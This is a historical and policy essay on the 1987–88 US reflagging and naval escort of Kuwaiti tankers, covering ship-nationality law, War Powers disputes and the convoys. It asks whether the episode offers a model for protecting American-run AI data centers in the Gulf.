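# Reflagging Kuwaiti Tankers in 1987–88 as a Model for Protecting Allied AI Data Centers

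## Kuwait's tankers in 1987 and the Gulf's AI data centers today

In 1987 the United States registered eleven Kuwaiti oil tankers as American ships and sent its navy to escort them through the Persian Gulf. Iran had been attacking ships that traded with Kuwait but had mostly avoided American ones. Reflagging, which means moving a ship from one country's register to another's, changes the ship's legal nationality, so an Iranian attack on any of the eleven would now be an attack on an American ship. The escort mission, Operation Earnest Will, ran from July 1987 to September 1988.

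American companies now build and run AI data centers in the Gulf, mainly in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Could American ownership or operation protect those data centers as the Reagan administration expected the American flag to protect Kuwait's tankers?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the next day Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data center facilities in the Gulf. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a policy study from the Washington research institute Brookings, opens with this episode. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but President Trump declared the ceasefire over in July, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. In early December, talks had stalled, the United States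 was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026).

### The Tanker War to the spring of 1987

Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988, mostly on land. Their attacks on merchant shipping, known as the Tanker War, grew out of the different ways they exported oil. All of Iran's oil exports left by sea, many of them from the loading terminal on Kharg Island. Iran had destroyed Iraq's Gulf terminal early in the war and persuaded Syria to shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean, so Iraq built up pipeline capacity through Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Under Secretary of State Armacost (1987) told the Senate in *U.S. Policy in the Persian Gulf and Kuwaiti Reflagging* that Iraq was exporting 1.5 million barrels a day,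 none of it across the Gulf.

Iraq could therefore hurt Iran at sea, and Iran could not do the same to Iraq. Iraq had attacked ships near Iran's northernmost ports since 1981, and in early 1984 it extended the attacks to Kharg. Armacost thought Iraq wanted to regain at sea the momentum it had lost on land against a country with three times its population, and to cut the revenue that paid for Iran's war.

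Analysts at the time suspected that Iraq had a further purpose when it announced a "blockade" of Kharg in February 1984. Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet, if anyone stopped its oil exports, and the United States had vowed to keep the strait open. The analysts thought Iraq was daring Iran to act on its threat, because a crisis over the strait might bring in outside powers, who would push Iran to negotiate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq makes calculated threat on Iran* gave this interpretation. It was conjecture, but it fits what each side wanted. Iraq had been asking for a negotiated end to the war for months, and Iran refused to talk while Saddam Hussein held power.

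Iran left the strait open, but in May 1984 it began attacking neutral ships that served the Arab states backing Iraq, because no ships were serving Iraq itself. It hit a Kuwaiti tanker near Bahrain on May 13 and a Saudi tanker in Saudi waters five days later. According to Country Studies' *The Tanker War, 1984-87*, Iran was warning that no Gulf state would be safe while Iraq kept interfering with Iranian shipping. After that, Iran mostly answered Iraqi attacks one for one. *Deterrence Without Escalation* (Mobley 2022), a study of declassified American and British records, explains that Iran preferred to keep the war on land, where it had the advantage.

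The yearly totals below come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988), which reprints the count that American newspapers used most.

| Period | Attacks by Iraq | Attacks by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 | 0 |
| 1982 | 22 | 0 |
| 1983 | 16 | 0 |
| 1984 | 53 | 18 |
| 1985 | 33 | 14 |
| 1986 | 66 | 45 |
| January–April 1987 | 26 | 17 |

Other counts differ a good deal. For 1986 the United Nations listed 84 attacks, against 111 here.

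Most ships still got through. Armacost told the senators that attacks had hit fewer than 1 percent of the ships passing through the Gulf, that insurance rates had settled after the first alarm, and that "the world learned to live with the tanker war." Country Studies reports more serious damage, saying the attacks halved Iran's oil exports and cut Gulf shipping by a quarter. Armacost is the better witness on the general state of the Gulf, because he was there to defend a military commitment and had every reason to exaggerate the danger. So the United States stepped in after Iran singled out Kuwait, not because the oil had stopped.

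### Why Iran singled out Kuwait

In September 1986 Iran began to single out Kuwaiti ships and ships of any flag sailing to or from Kuwait. Kuwait was giving Iraq money, and under a prewar agreement from 1972 its port was open to cargo bound for Iraq, some of which was arms. Kuwait was not fighting, and Iran did not formally call it a belligerent, but Mobley writes that Iran saw it as very nearly one. Iran said publicly that it wanted the support for Iraq to stop. Armacost said Iran also had an unstated, longer-term aim of breaking Kuwait first and then working through the other Gulf monarchies until it dominated the region.

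Groups inspired by Iran stepped up sabotage inside Kuwait at the same time. In *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*, Secretary of Defense Weinberger (1987) conceded that Kuwait was still exporting oil and that Iran's campaign had not changed Kuwaiti policy. The campaign had, however, led the Kuwaiti government to look for a protector.

A superpower's flag seemed to protect ships well. The United Nations list for 1984 to 1986 has thirty-five attacks on Liberian-flagged ships and five on Kuwaiti ones (most of Kuwait's trade moved under other flags), and it identifies none on American or Soviet ships. Weinberger emphasized this record, writing that the Navy had escorted four to ten American-flagged ships a month for four years and that neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked any of them.

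That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four to ten ships a month comes to between about 190 and 480 over the four years. At Armacost's rate of less than 1 percent, one would expect fewer than five hits, and possibly fewer than two, even with no escort and no special flag. Iran may well have been avoiding American ships, as Weinberger believed, but the numbers alone could not prove it.

### Kuwait asks Moscow and Washington

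Kuwait first raised the idea of outside help with its neighbors at a November 1986 summit of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. The other members felt they lacked the means to help directly but did not object to Kuwait looking elsewhere. In December Kuwait asked the Soviet Union to protect its tankers. On December 10 the state-owned Kuwait Oil Tanker Company also wrote to ask the US Coast Guard what American registration would involve. The Coast Guard treated the letter as routine, since about fifty foreign ships had moved to the American register in recent years.

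A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, blames Kuwait's approach to Moscow on the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, which had just become public. Kuwait had good reason to wonder whose side Washington was on. But Iran had been singling out Kuwaiti trade since September, before the story broke, so Kuwait already needed help, and the scandal can explain only where it went for it.

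Weinberger's report gives a dated chronology of what followed. On January 13, 1987, Kuwait asked the American embassy whether the Navy would protect reflagged tankers, and American officials learned that Moscow had made a similar offer. Washington's replies were proper but rather cool. On January 29 it said that Kuwait could register ships if they met the requirements, and on February 6 that the Navy protected all American-flagged ships as far as its available forces allowed. In late February the administration learned that the Soviet Union had agreed to reflag and protect five tankers. On March 2 the Kuwaiti company asked to put six under the American flag, and on March 7 the United States offered to protect all eleven.

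Kuwait signaled within three days that it would accept the American offer, and formally accepted on April 2, subject to American rules on ownership, crew and safety. It still chartered three Soviet tankers. Armacost attributed this to Kuwait's habit of balancing between the powers and its wish to involve as many permanent members of the UN Security Council as possible.

Armacost named two specific US interests: helping Kuwait stand up to Iran, so that Iran would not try the same thing on its neighbors, and limiting Soviet influence in the Gulf. Mobley's longer list includes a general tilt toward Iraq, freedom of navigation, and the need to reassure the Gulf monarchies after the arms scandal. Kelley (2007), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Better lucky than good*, judges that Cold War considerations came first.

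The chronology mostly supports Kelley. Iran did test a new Chinese-made anti-ship missile, the Silkworm, in late February, which could explain some of the new urgency but not the number of tankers Washington offered to reflag. Kuwait had asked for six American flags, and the only evident reason to offer eleven was to leave no tankers for Moscow to protect. Armacost was fairly open about the worry behind the offer. He said that if the Soviet Union took on a large share of protecting Gulf oil, the Gulf states would come under great pressure to open their ports to its navy.

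Oil mattered too, although the Gulf supplied only about 6 percent of American oil consumption in 1986, compared with 30 percent of Western Europe's and 60 percent of Japan's. Weinberger argued that oil has a single world market, so a shortage anywhere would raise the price for Americans as well.

The risks were clear before the first convoy sailed. In mid-May a mine near Kuwait damaged one of the chartered Soviet tankers, and within a day, on May 17, an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the American frigate USS Stark with missiles.

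### Why American firms build compute in the Gulf

"Compute" is the industry's word for the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. An AI data center is a very large building, or a campus of them, filled with specialized processors and surrounded by the equipment that powers and cools them. Some of the work is training, which produces a new model, and most of the rest is inference, which answers users' requests. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, while inference runs better close to its users.

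The largest data centers need gigawatts of electricity, about the output of a big power station. They are hard to hide and fairly easy to disable. An attacker can take a whole cluster offline by knocking out the cooling system or the transformers, without reaching the chips.

Electricity is also the main reason to build in the Gulf. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American power in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published as war with Iran loomed. A grid connection in the United States can take years, and some counties have stopped approving new data centers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and quick permits. Their sovereign wealth funds have also invested in AI infrastructure at a time when several leading developers depend on private capital.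 In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with both governments to build data centers for the most advanced AI.

How much American firms need the Gulf is debatable. Brookings notes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries, and leaves open how much data center construction has to happen abroad.

CSIS describes China as a workable alternative supplier for the Gulf states, with less advanced chips but fewer conditions on them and a lead in openly available models. The Emirati AI company G42 gave up its Chinese technology under American pressure, and in late 2025 Washington approved exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on strict security terms. This resembles the pattern in Weinberger's chronology, in which a small, rich state has offers from two rival powers and Washington improves its own. The resemblance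 is limited because Moscow was offering protection in 1987, whereas CSIS describes China as offering equipment.

Gulf states that host data centers and the American firms that build them depend on each other. The states need American chips and software, which Washington can withhold through export controls. The firms need the states' power, land and money, and cannot easily leave once they have built there. Brookings worries that this gives the host state leverage in a dispute, and that concentrating so much compute abroad could lead to new American commitments to defend it.

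Iran can strike the data centers no matter who owns them. CSIS warned before the war that Iran and its allies, which had targeted refineries and pipelines in earlier conflicts, might target data centers next.

In 1987 the ships at risk were Kuwaiti, and the United States registered them under its own flag. The Gulf's data centers involve companies from more than one country from the start. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, the largest of the planned sites, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate.

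### Protecting an ally and protecting an asset

Extended deterrence means preventing an attack on an ally or its assets by threatening to respond on the ally's behalf. The state that makes the threat, here the United States, is the patron. The threat's weak point is credibility, because an attacker who is sure that a country will retaliate for its own losses may doubt that it will retaliate for an ally's. Reflagging removed some of that doubt by making the Kuwaiti tankers American merchant ships, which the Navy already protected.

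Reflagging also limited what the United States promised. Weinberger told Congress that protecting the eleven tankers was not part of an "open-ended unilateral American commitment" to defend neutral shipping in the Gulf. The arrangement did not cover Kuwait's territory, its oil terminals or the other ships that carried most of its crude. The eleven tankers carried mainly refined products and liquefied gas.

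A promise to defend an ally covers its land, people and government, and leaves the patron to judge how much harm calls for a response. A promise to defend an asset is much narrower. It makes the patron's threat to retaliate clearer, because the attacker knows exactly what is off limits, but it also shows him where he can hit the ally instead. The administration wanted to reassure Kuwait while guaranteeing only the ships, and the two were easy to confuse. Armacost began his testimony by admitting that officials had not explained clearly how the reflagging differed from their broader policy in the Gulf.

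Nationality is harder to establish for a data center than for a tanker. A tanker has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and in international waters it is outside any country's territory. A data center in Abu Dhabi is on Emirati territory, so a drone strike on an American company's servers there is also an attack on the Emirates, and the United States can hardly defend the servers without Emirati help. Iran would have to believe that an attack on the site was an attack on the United States because the building was American-owned, or Emirati-owned but American-operated, even though it is in another country.

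## How a Kuwaiti tanker became an American ship

The supertanker al-Rekkah was built in Nagasaki in the 1970s and belonged to the state-owned Kuwait Oil Tanker Company. On July 21, 1987, it became an American ship, the Bridgeton of Philadelphia, and the next day it sailed in the first convoy. The reflagging had taken about three months and was mostly paperwork.

Owners usually change flags to save money on wages, taxes or safety rules, but the company described Kuwait's reasons only as "political" in its April 24 letter to the US Coast Guard, quoted in *The Nationality of Ships and International Responsibility* (Mertus, 1988).

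The tankers' new names included Bridgeton, Ocean City, Surf City and Sea Isle City, all places in New Jersey. A congressman from the state joked that the Kuwaiti fleet "reads like a road map of southern New Jersey." According to press reports reprinted in *Ship Covers Relating to the Iran/Iraq Tanker War* (Brennan, 2018), he could not find out who had picked the names, and the law did not require the ships to be renamed.

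### A Delaware company with a Kuwaiti owner

The law required an American owner. A corporation organized under US law can register a ship for foreign trade if its chief executive, its chairman and most of its directors are US citizens. So Kuwait set up Chesapeake Shipping, Inc., in Delaware and sold it the eleven tankers. Americans filled the required posts, but Kuwait controlled the stock, as Collier, Gallis and colleagues (1987) told Congress in *The Persian Gulf and the U.S. Naval Presence*.

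Mertus calls Chesapeake a "paper company," and the details she collected support that description. Its address was care of another firm, which could not supply any information about Chesapeake's executives. A separate company in Houston recruited the crews. On May 21 the Coast Guard wrote to Tim Stafford at the Kuwait Oil Tanker Company about the inspections, and a week later the Federal Communications Commission sent its telex about the ships' radios to Tim Stafford at Chesapeake Shipping.

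Kuwait therefore kept the economic ownership. This was legal because the rule concerned who ran the company. Americans had to hold a majority of the shares only if the United States was at war or the president had declared a national emergency. The administration avoided this requirement by asking for safety waivers in the interest of "national defense" without declaring an emergency. Staff of the House committee on merchant shipping warned at the time that a declaration would force a change in Chesapeake's shareholders.

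### One American aboard

Every American-flagged ship must have an American master, the legal term for a merchant captain. Only ships leaving a US port also needed their other officers and three-quarters of their remaining seamen to be American. The tankers were unlikely to visit a US port, so the master was the only American each had to carry.

Representative Helen Bentley of Maryland objected to this loophole, and Congress closed it in January 1988 with a law that applied the crew rules wherever a ship sailed. The law still allowed waivers for national defense, so it did not necessarily put American crews on the tankers.

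The safety inspection was the harder requirement. Coast Guard and company officials noted at a meeting in April 1987 that the tankers might fall below internationally accepted standards in many areas, including steering gear, fire protection and electrical installation. Inspectors began work in Kuwait on May 12. Two days later, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft asked for waivers under a 1950 law that the Truman administration had designed to help move troops and supplies to Korea.

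The Coast Guard granted the waivers on May 29. According to the House staff, the Coast Guard had no discretion once the Pentagon had asked for them. The ships got one year to meet some American equipment rules, such as those on lifesaving gear and flares, and two years to complete the inspections that needed a dry dock. The Federal Communications Commission added a one-year exemption for radio equipment. But the Coast Guard refused to waive the rules on life preservers or to overlook any "manifestly unsafe conditions" that its inspectors found.

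Weinberger assured Congress that the waivers covered only American specifications stricter than the international ones, and that inspectors had found no major problems. The officials' list from April was more worrying, but it recorded possible problems before anyone had inspected the ships. The inspections were fairly light because each tanker was available only briefly. The Coast Guard concentrated on the main safety areas and gave the owner a year to comply fully with the rest. It had inspected all eleven tankers by mid-June.

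### What Washington gained

The United States got considerable power over the ships in exchange for its flag. Weinberger listed the main elements: Chesapeake came under American tax and corporation law, the Department of Transportation could requisition the use or title of a tanker in a crisis, and the owner needed the US government's permission to move a ship to another country's register.

The most useful power in 1987 was control over where the tankers went and what they carried. Iran had been stopping merchant ships since September 1985 to look for arms bound for Iraq, and in January 1986 it searched an American one. The law of naval war gives a belligerent some right to make such searches. Weinberger answered that Washington could now guarantee that the tankers carried no contraband, meaning goods for the enemy's war effort. If Iran wanted to search them, he said, the American escorts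 would certify this.

Armacost contrasted the reflagging with Kuwait's charter of three Soviet tankers, which was a short-term lease. The reflagged ships came under American law, and he said the Gulf states took this as a sign of long-term ties.

### Was the link genuine?

International law also requires a connection between a ship and its flag. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, to which the United States was a party, lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. The state must also have effective jurisdiction and control over the ship's administrative, technical and social affairs. Governments adopted the rule with flags of convenience in mind, meaning registers such as Liberia's and Panama's that accept foreign owners for low fees and with little scrutiny.

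Weinberger told Congress that the tankers' American nationality was "authentic." Critics thought this absurd, given the Kuwaiti shareholder and the mostly foreign crews. Heller's *A Case Study of U.S. Reflagging Operations During the Iran-Iraq War* quotes a Duke Law Journal article that found "very little about the tanker that is American." Heller also calls the administration's reasoning circular, because it relied on the flag to create a link that should have existed before the ship could fly it.

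The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, replied in testimony to Congress that the tankers "generally" met American standards, and that the waivers applied only where those standards went beyond international ones. Weinberger's report argued more broadly that the conditions for registering a ship and the powers that follow from registration gave the United States effective jurisdiction over the tankers, and that this jurisdiction was the genuine link.

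Heller has a point, since the most important items on Weinberger's list (tax, requisition and the veto on leaving the registry) all came with registration. But the convention is circular too, because it describes the link largely in terms of jurisdiction and control, which a state can hardly exercise over a foreign ship before registering it.

The history of the rule also favors the administration. Wolfrum's *Reflagging and Escort Operation in the Persian Gulf* traces how governments weakened it. In 1955 the UN's International Law Commission drafted a stricter version, under which other countries would have to recognize a ship's nationality only if the flag state, or people or companies with specified ties to it, owned more than half of the ship. The commission replaced this a year later with the vaguer "genuine link," and the final convention set no penalty for lacking one. Chesapeake would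 probably have passed even the discarded test, which accepted a company formed under the flag state's law with its registered office there, regardless of who owned the company.

The International Court of Justice has not been much stricter. In 1960 it interpreted a treaty that reserved seats on a maritime safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations." It counted registered tonnage, so Liberia and Panama qualified even though foreigners owned most of their ships. Critics of loose registration prefer to cite Judge Philip Jessup's separate opinion in a 1970 case, which was not part of the court's judgment. Jessup wrote that countries need not recognize a flag if the flag state has not checked the ship's management, ownership, jurisdiction and control, a test Bridgeton might have failed.

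Mertus and Wolfrum both conclude that the reflagging was lawful. Mertus thinks registration with valid papers is enough, even though she says the United States had "little or no connection" to the ships. Wolfrum writes that no state has the right to look behind a ship's flag. The United States also had reasons to favor a loose rule on registration. American interests controlled about a third of all tonnage under flags of convenience, according to a 1980 UN report that Mertus cites.

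An international court addressed the question more directly twelve years after the reflagging. In 1997 Guinea seized the Saiga, a small tanker that was refueling fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines but had a Cypriot owner, Scottish managers and a mostly Ukrainian crew. Guinea argued that without a genuine link it did not have to recognize the ship's nationality. In M/V Saiga (No. 2) (1999) the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed. It held that the rule exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that doubts whether a flag state is controlling its ships properly can report this to the flag state, which must then investigate.

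Some lawyers reject that reading. *A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* argues for treating nationality in peacetime much as the law of naval war treats it. It also examines the bans on Russian shipping that followed the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union's port ban, for example, covers ships that left the Russian register on or after the day of the invasion. A government can evidently refuse to be bound by a change of flag that it expects to be an evasion.

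Iran could have made a similar argument in 1987. Heller cites the London Declaration of 1909, an agreement on naval warfare under which a belligerent's ship generally kept its enemy character even if it switched to a neutral flag during a war. By that rule, Bridgeton was still a legitimate target if Kuwait was a belligerent. But the argument was weak because the declaration never came into force and Iran did not formally treat Kuwait as a belligerent.

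The tankers' link to the United States was thin but legally sufficient. Kuwait could keep the profits and most of the crew could be foreign, because other countries had already agreed to accept the nationality recorded in a ship's papers. They have no comparable agreement for buildings such as data centers.

### Was the flag legally necessary?

Once the ships were American, the United States needed no new treaty to protect them, because the Navy already had a standing mission to protect American-flagged ships.

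Protection was still not automatic. In mid-May the administration told Kuwait that protection would begin only after Washington had formally approved all the arrangements. Armacost called protecting American-flagged ships a "general policy," and said the administration had considered Kuwait's request carefully before reaffirming it as a "policy decision."

The record suggests that policy, rather than law, kept the Navy from escorting foreign ships, although the reflagging is often explained by a legal ban. Neither Weinberger nor Armacost cited any such law when they explained the plan to Congress, even though it would have been an easy answer to critics who asked why Kuwait needed American flags. Weinberger wrote only that nobody had asked the United States to protect other countries' ships and that it did not intend to do so alone. When Taft requested the waivers, he said that reflagging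 was necessary to "facilitate" naval protection, a weaker claim than that it would make protection legal.

Heller finds no legal objection to escorting the tankers under Kuwait's own flag, which some members of Congress preferred. The administration provided even better evidence in the spring of 1988, when it decided to extend the Navy's protection to neutral ships that did not fly the American flag. It did this as a matter of policy, without waiting for Congress to change the law. Reuters reported that Kuwait welcomed the plan.

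International law is less clear. Wolfrum assumes that Washington reflagged the tankers to make the escorts legal. Heller sees no problem with escorting Kuwaiti-flagged tankers, but he calls the wider protection of 1988 "legally unsound" on the grounds that a warship may normally intervene only for ships under its own flag. Reflagging avoided that objection. It was also a stronger response to Moscow, which had offered Kuwait the Soviet flag, and it limited the commitment to eleven named ships.

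Reflagging made the U.S. commitment to protect the tankers easier to justify and limit, but the case is not evidence that the United States must make an ally's asset American before it may defend the asset.

### Congress and the War Powers Resolution

The administration announced its offer to Kuwait on March 23, 1987, but Congress paid fairly little attention until the Iraqi attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors in May. The Senate then voted 91 to 5 to require a report, before the reflagging went ahead, on how the Navy would protect the ships. Weinberger produced his report in response.

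Attempts to stop or delay the plan failed. The Senate voted down a bill by Claiborne Pell to prohibit the reflagging. In July the House asked for a 90-day delay in a nonbinding resolution, and Senate Democrats failed three times to force a vote on a similar one.

The more serious dispute was over the War Powers Resolution, which Congress had passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances," to report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end the operation within 60 days of the report's due date unless Congress authorizes it or extends the deadline. If the resolution had applied from the first convoy on July 22, the escorts would have needed congressional approval by late September.

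The administration said that the War Powers Resolution did not apply. Weinberger argued that nobody had attacked an American vessel in the Gulf before Iraq hit the Stark, that the Iraqi attack was a mistake, and that the escorts were there to deter attacks. Officials also pointed out that the United States was neutral in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Move to Use War Powers Act Against Gulf Policy*. After the Stark attack, Secretary of State Shultz had sent Congress a letter much like a War Powers report, but the president had decided not to submit a report under the resolution.

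The administration told Congress that the Gulf was safe enough for the War Powers Resolution not to apply. That claim was defensible in June but hard to believe by the autumn, after the tanker Bridgeton had struck a mine two days into the first convoy and American forces had fired on an Iranian ship laying mines on September 21. It also conflicted with the administration's earlier statement to the Coast Guard that national defense required waivers of the safety rules.

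The House staff suggested that invoking the War Powers Resolution might amount to declaring a national emergency, which would have required Americans to take majority ownership of Chesapeake. No one ever tested this interpretation.

In the summer of 1987, 110 members of the House, led by Mike Lowry of Washington, and three senators sued the president. At first they also challenged the legality of the reflagging, but they dropped that claim in September. The court therefore never ruled on it, and the arguments over Chesapeake and the genuine link remained confined to hearings and law journals.

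Judge George Revercomb dismissed what was left of the case, *Lowry v. Reagan*, on December 18, 1987. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that the plaintiffs' real dispute was with their fellow legislators, because Congress had considered several bills on the subject without agreeing on any, and that a court should not impose a consensus on Congress. He also considered the existence of hostilities a political question, on which the country needed to speak with one voice. A ruling that hostilities existed, he reasoned, might make other countries doubt American neutrality. He said he would have had a case to decide if Congress had passed a joint resolution declaring that hostilities existed and the president had still refused to report.

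The appeals court dismissed the case in October 1988, after Iran and Iraq had agreed to a ceasefire. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* counts eight such lawsuits between 1973 and 2012. In seven of them, the courts did not rule on the merits.

Congress had the power to stop the escorts but could not agree to use it. Reflagging the tankers helped the president because he could present a new commitment to Kuwait as part of the Navy's longstanding practice of protecting American ships.

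### Leaving the register

The Navy stopped escorting individual convoys in September 1988, a month after the ceasefire. Its warships monitored zones of the Gulf instead and continued to protect the reflagged tankers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy to End Tanker Convoy Duty in Persian Gulf*.

On December 6 Kuwait's information minister said his government was ready to take its ships back and give up American protection. He called the reflagging "strictly a commercial operation," according to the energy newsletter MEES (*Kuwait Plans to Restore National Flag to US Registered Tankers*, 1988). The tanker company had told the Coast Guard the opposite twenty months earlier.

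Returning tankers to the Kuwaiti flag took longer than moving them to the American one. The two governments disagreed about a provision of US law and did not agree to return six tankers until May 1989, as MEES's *Kuwaiti Flag Restored to Six Kuwaiti Tankers* (1989) reported. Kuwait needed Washington's consent even though it had controlled the shares throughout.

Bridgeton was not among the six. It stayed on the American register until the late 1990s, then moved to the Panamanian register as the Pacific Blue. Shipbreakers in India scrapped it in 2002.

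## The convoys, Iran's attacks and the American reprisals

The Navy met the tankers in the Gulf of Oman and took them through the Strait of Hormuz to the edge of Kuwait's territorial waters, a run of about 500 miles according to the short history *Operation Earnest Will*. It brought them out the same way. The convoys were small. A cruiser and a destroyer escorted Bridgeton and the gas carrier Gas Prince on the first one, and convoys of two warships with two or three merchant ships remained common. One unusually large convoy had eight tankers. In *Crisis Management*, Smith (1991), who served on the frigate Thach, one of the escorts, calls it the largest convoy by tonnage since the Second World War.

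Other warships waited at each end of the strait and off Qatar to support the escorts, and an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman provided air cover. American radar planes based in Riyadh watched the northern Gulf, and Saudi radar planes watched the south. The Saudi flights were secret, and the convoys lost this coverage for a time after members of Congress revealed the flights to the press.

Kuwait supplied two large barges, which the Americans anchored in the northern Gulf as bases for Army helicopters, patrol boats and Navy commandos. Smith credits the barges with almost ending Iran's small-boat attacks and minelaying in that area.

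The deployment was much larger than the administration had planned. Weinberger told Congress in June 1987 that he would add three warships to the five already in the Gulf. By the end of the year, more than thirty were in the region, according to Selby's *Without Clear Objectives* (1997), a Naval War College paper. *Burden Sharing* (1990), a study by Congress's auditors at GAO, puts the peak at 18. The figures probably differ because Selby counts the carrier and battleship groups that mostly stayed outside the Gulf. Smith puts the peak at about 15,000 military personnel. Selby says the Navy had to commit about seven ships for each one on patrol, to allow for training, transit and repairs.

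### When the escorts could fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when and against whom forces may fire. Under the rules Weinberger described to Congress, a captain could act without asking permission against a "hostile act," such as a missile launch, or against "hostile intent," meaning a threat of imminent attack. Hostile intent included an aircraft moving into firing position or a missile battery locking its targeting radar onto a ship. The captain could defend American merchant ships on the same terms as his own ship.

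An American commander could use only as much force as it took to stop an attack. Anything further needed approval from the president and the secretary of defense. At a White House meeting on May 18, the day after Iraq hit the Stark, officials said forces should respond only against the actual attacker and could not strike Iran's land mass without Washington's approval, according to minutes that Mobley cites. British diplomats learned in June that the rules also excluded preemptive strikes. Few American officials favored destroying Iran's Silkworm missiles before Iran used them.

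These rules suited an attack by a boat or plane that an escort could see. They let a captain do little about a mine, since whoever laid it had usually left hours or days earlier, or about a missile from a distant launcher on land. In those cases any response depended on a decision in Washington.

In a special estimate in June 1987, American intelligence agencies warned that Iran would probably respond first with terrorism and attacks on unescorted ships, and would eventually attack an escorted tanker if those failed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the analysts were speculating. Weinberger told Congress that Iran was unlikely to openly attack an American-flagged ship, especially one with an escort. He did mention mines as a threat to Kuwait's ports, because Iran could use them without admitting it. Iranian mines had damaged six ships before the first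 convoy sailed, according to Kelley, but the Navy had no minesweepers in the Gulf.

### Mines: Bridgeton and Iran Ajr

Bridgeton hit a moored mine on July 24, about 20 miles west of Iran's Farsi Island. The explosion damaged two cargo tanks and hurt nobody. The tanker continued to Kuwait under its own power. Its escort warships could not protect it from mines, and they followed behind it because their thin hulls were more vulnerable to another mine.

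Iran denied responsibility and attributed the damage to the "hand of God," although its prime minister called it an "irreparable blow" to American prestige. But Kelley reports that Iran had laid at least sixty mines in three areas.

Washington considered a reprisal and decided against it. Reagan told his advisers that he wanted a "calm and steady course" and that they should first find out what had happened. Weinberger later explained that the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. American officials told the British embassy that the incident was not a clear-cut Iranian attack. The administration had threatened to attack any vessel it caught laying mines, but had not caught one.

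The Navy suspended the convoys for about a week. Kuwait lent it two tugs, Hunter and Striker, which multinational crews sailed ahead of the convoys with minesweeping gear, though they never swept a mine. The Navy also sent minesweeping helicopters. Its minesweeping ships were wooden vessels from the 1950s, and the first did not reach the Gulf until October 20. Iran's mines also brought in other navies. On August 10 a tanker chartered by an American company struck one off Fujairah, outside the Gulf, and the next day Britain and France said they would send minesweepers. Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands later did the same.

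On the night of September 21, Army helicopters flying from the frigate Jarrett found an Iranian landing craft, the Iran Ajr, laying mines in international waters off Bahrain, in an anchorage the convoys used. Reagan described the attack in a letter to Congress (Reagan Library 1987). The helicopters fired, and when the crew resumed laying mines, the helicopters attacked again with rockets and machine guns until the ship stopped. A boarding party found three dead crewmen and nine mines on deck. Two more men were missing, and the Americans rescued 26.

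The boarding party also found a logbook with the positions of earlier minefields. The Americans sent the survivors home through Oman and sank the ship.

Accounts differ on who in Iran was responsible. Reagan wrote that the crew belonged to the regular navy, while Kelley says the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force with more radical commanders, had sent the ship out. The timing supports Kelley, because Iran's president was due to address the United Nations the next day and wanted to discuss a ceasefire. Washington had told Tehran in July it would hold Iran's government responsible for whatever the Guards did in the Gulf.

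Even with this proof, the administration did nothing more. Crowe said it wanted to treat the episode as a single incident. Selby finds that inexplicable because, he argues, Iran could conclude that the United States would act only if it caught a minelayer at work, and would then destroy only that vessel. Any small boat could lay mines, so Iran risked little. Selby is right about the incentive, but Iran kept its mines ashore, and attacking them would have meant striking the mainland, which the White House was determined to avoid.

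In a brief clash on October 8, Iranian boats fired on three American helicopters on night patrol, and the helicopters fired back. According to Reagan's letter about the clash, also in the Reagan Library, they hit three boats and sank one. American patrol boats pulled six Iranians from the water, two of whom died. The rules of engagement worked as the administration intended, because the attackers were in plain view and the crews could respond at once. Reagan told Congress two days later that he considered the incident closed.

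### Missiles in Kuwaiti waters

Iran had captured Iraq's Faw peninsula in 1986, and during 1987 it moved Silkworm missiles there, within reach of Kuwait. The missile had a range of about 50 nautical miles and a warhead of roughly 1,100 pounds. Iran fired two in early September, but they did no damage.

On October 15 a missile hit the supertanker Sungari near Kuwait's main oil terminal. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Missile Strikes U.S.-Owned Tanker in Gulf* reported that an American company owned the ship but had registered it in Liberia. The ship was a total loss for insurance purposes. The next day a Silkworm from Faw hit the reflagged tanker Sea Isle City in Kuwaiti waters. The missile injured eighteen of the crew, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Missile attack on oil depot heats Gulf tensions* (1987), and blinded the American captain.

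American officials stressed that the escorts had already released Sea Isle City, according to the account *Operation Nimble Archer*. The Navy's job was to protect American ships in international waters. Once a tanker entered Kuwaiti waters, the warships left and its safety depended on Kuwait's air defenses.

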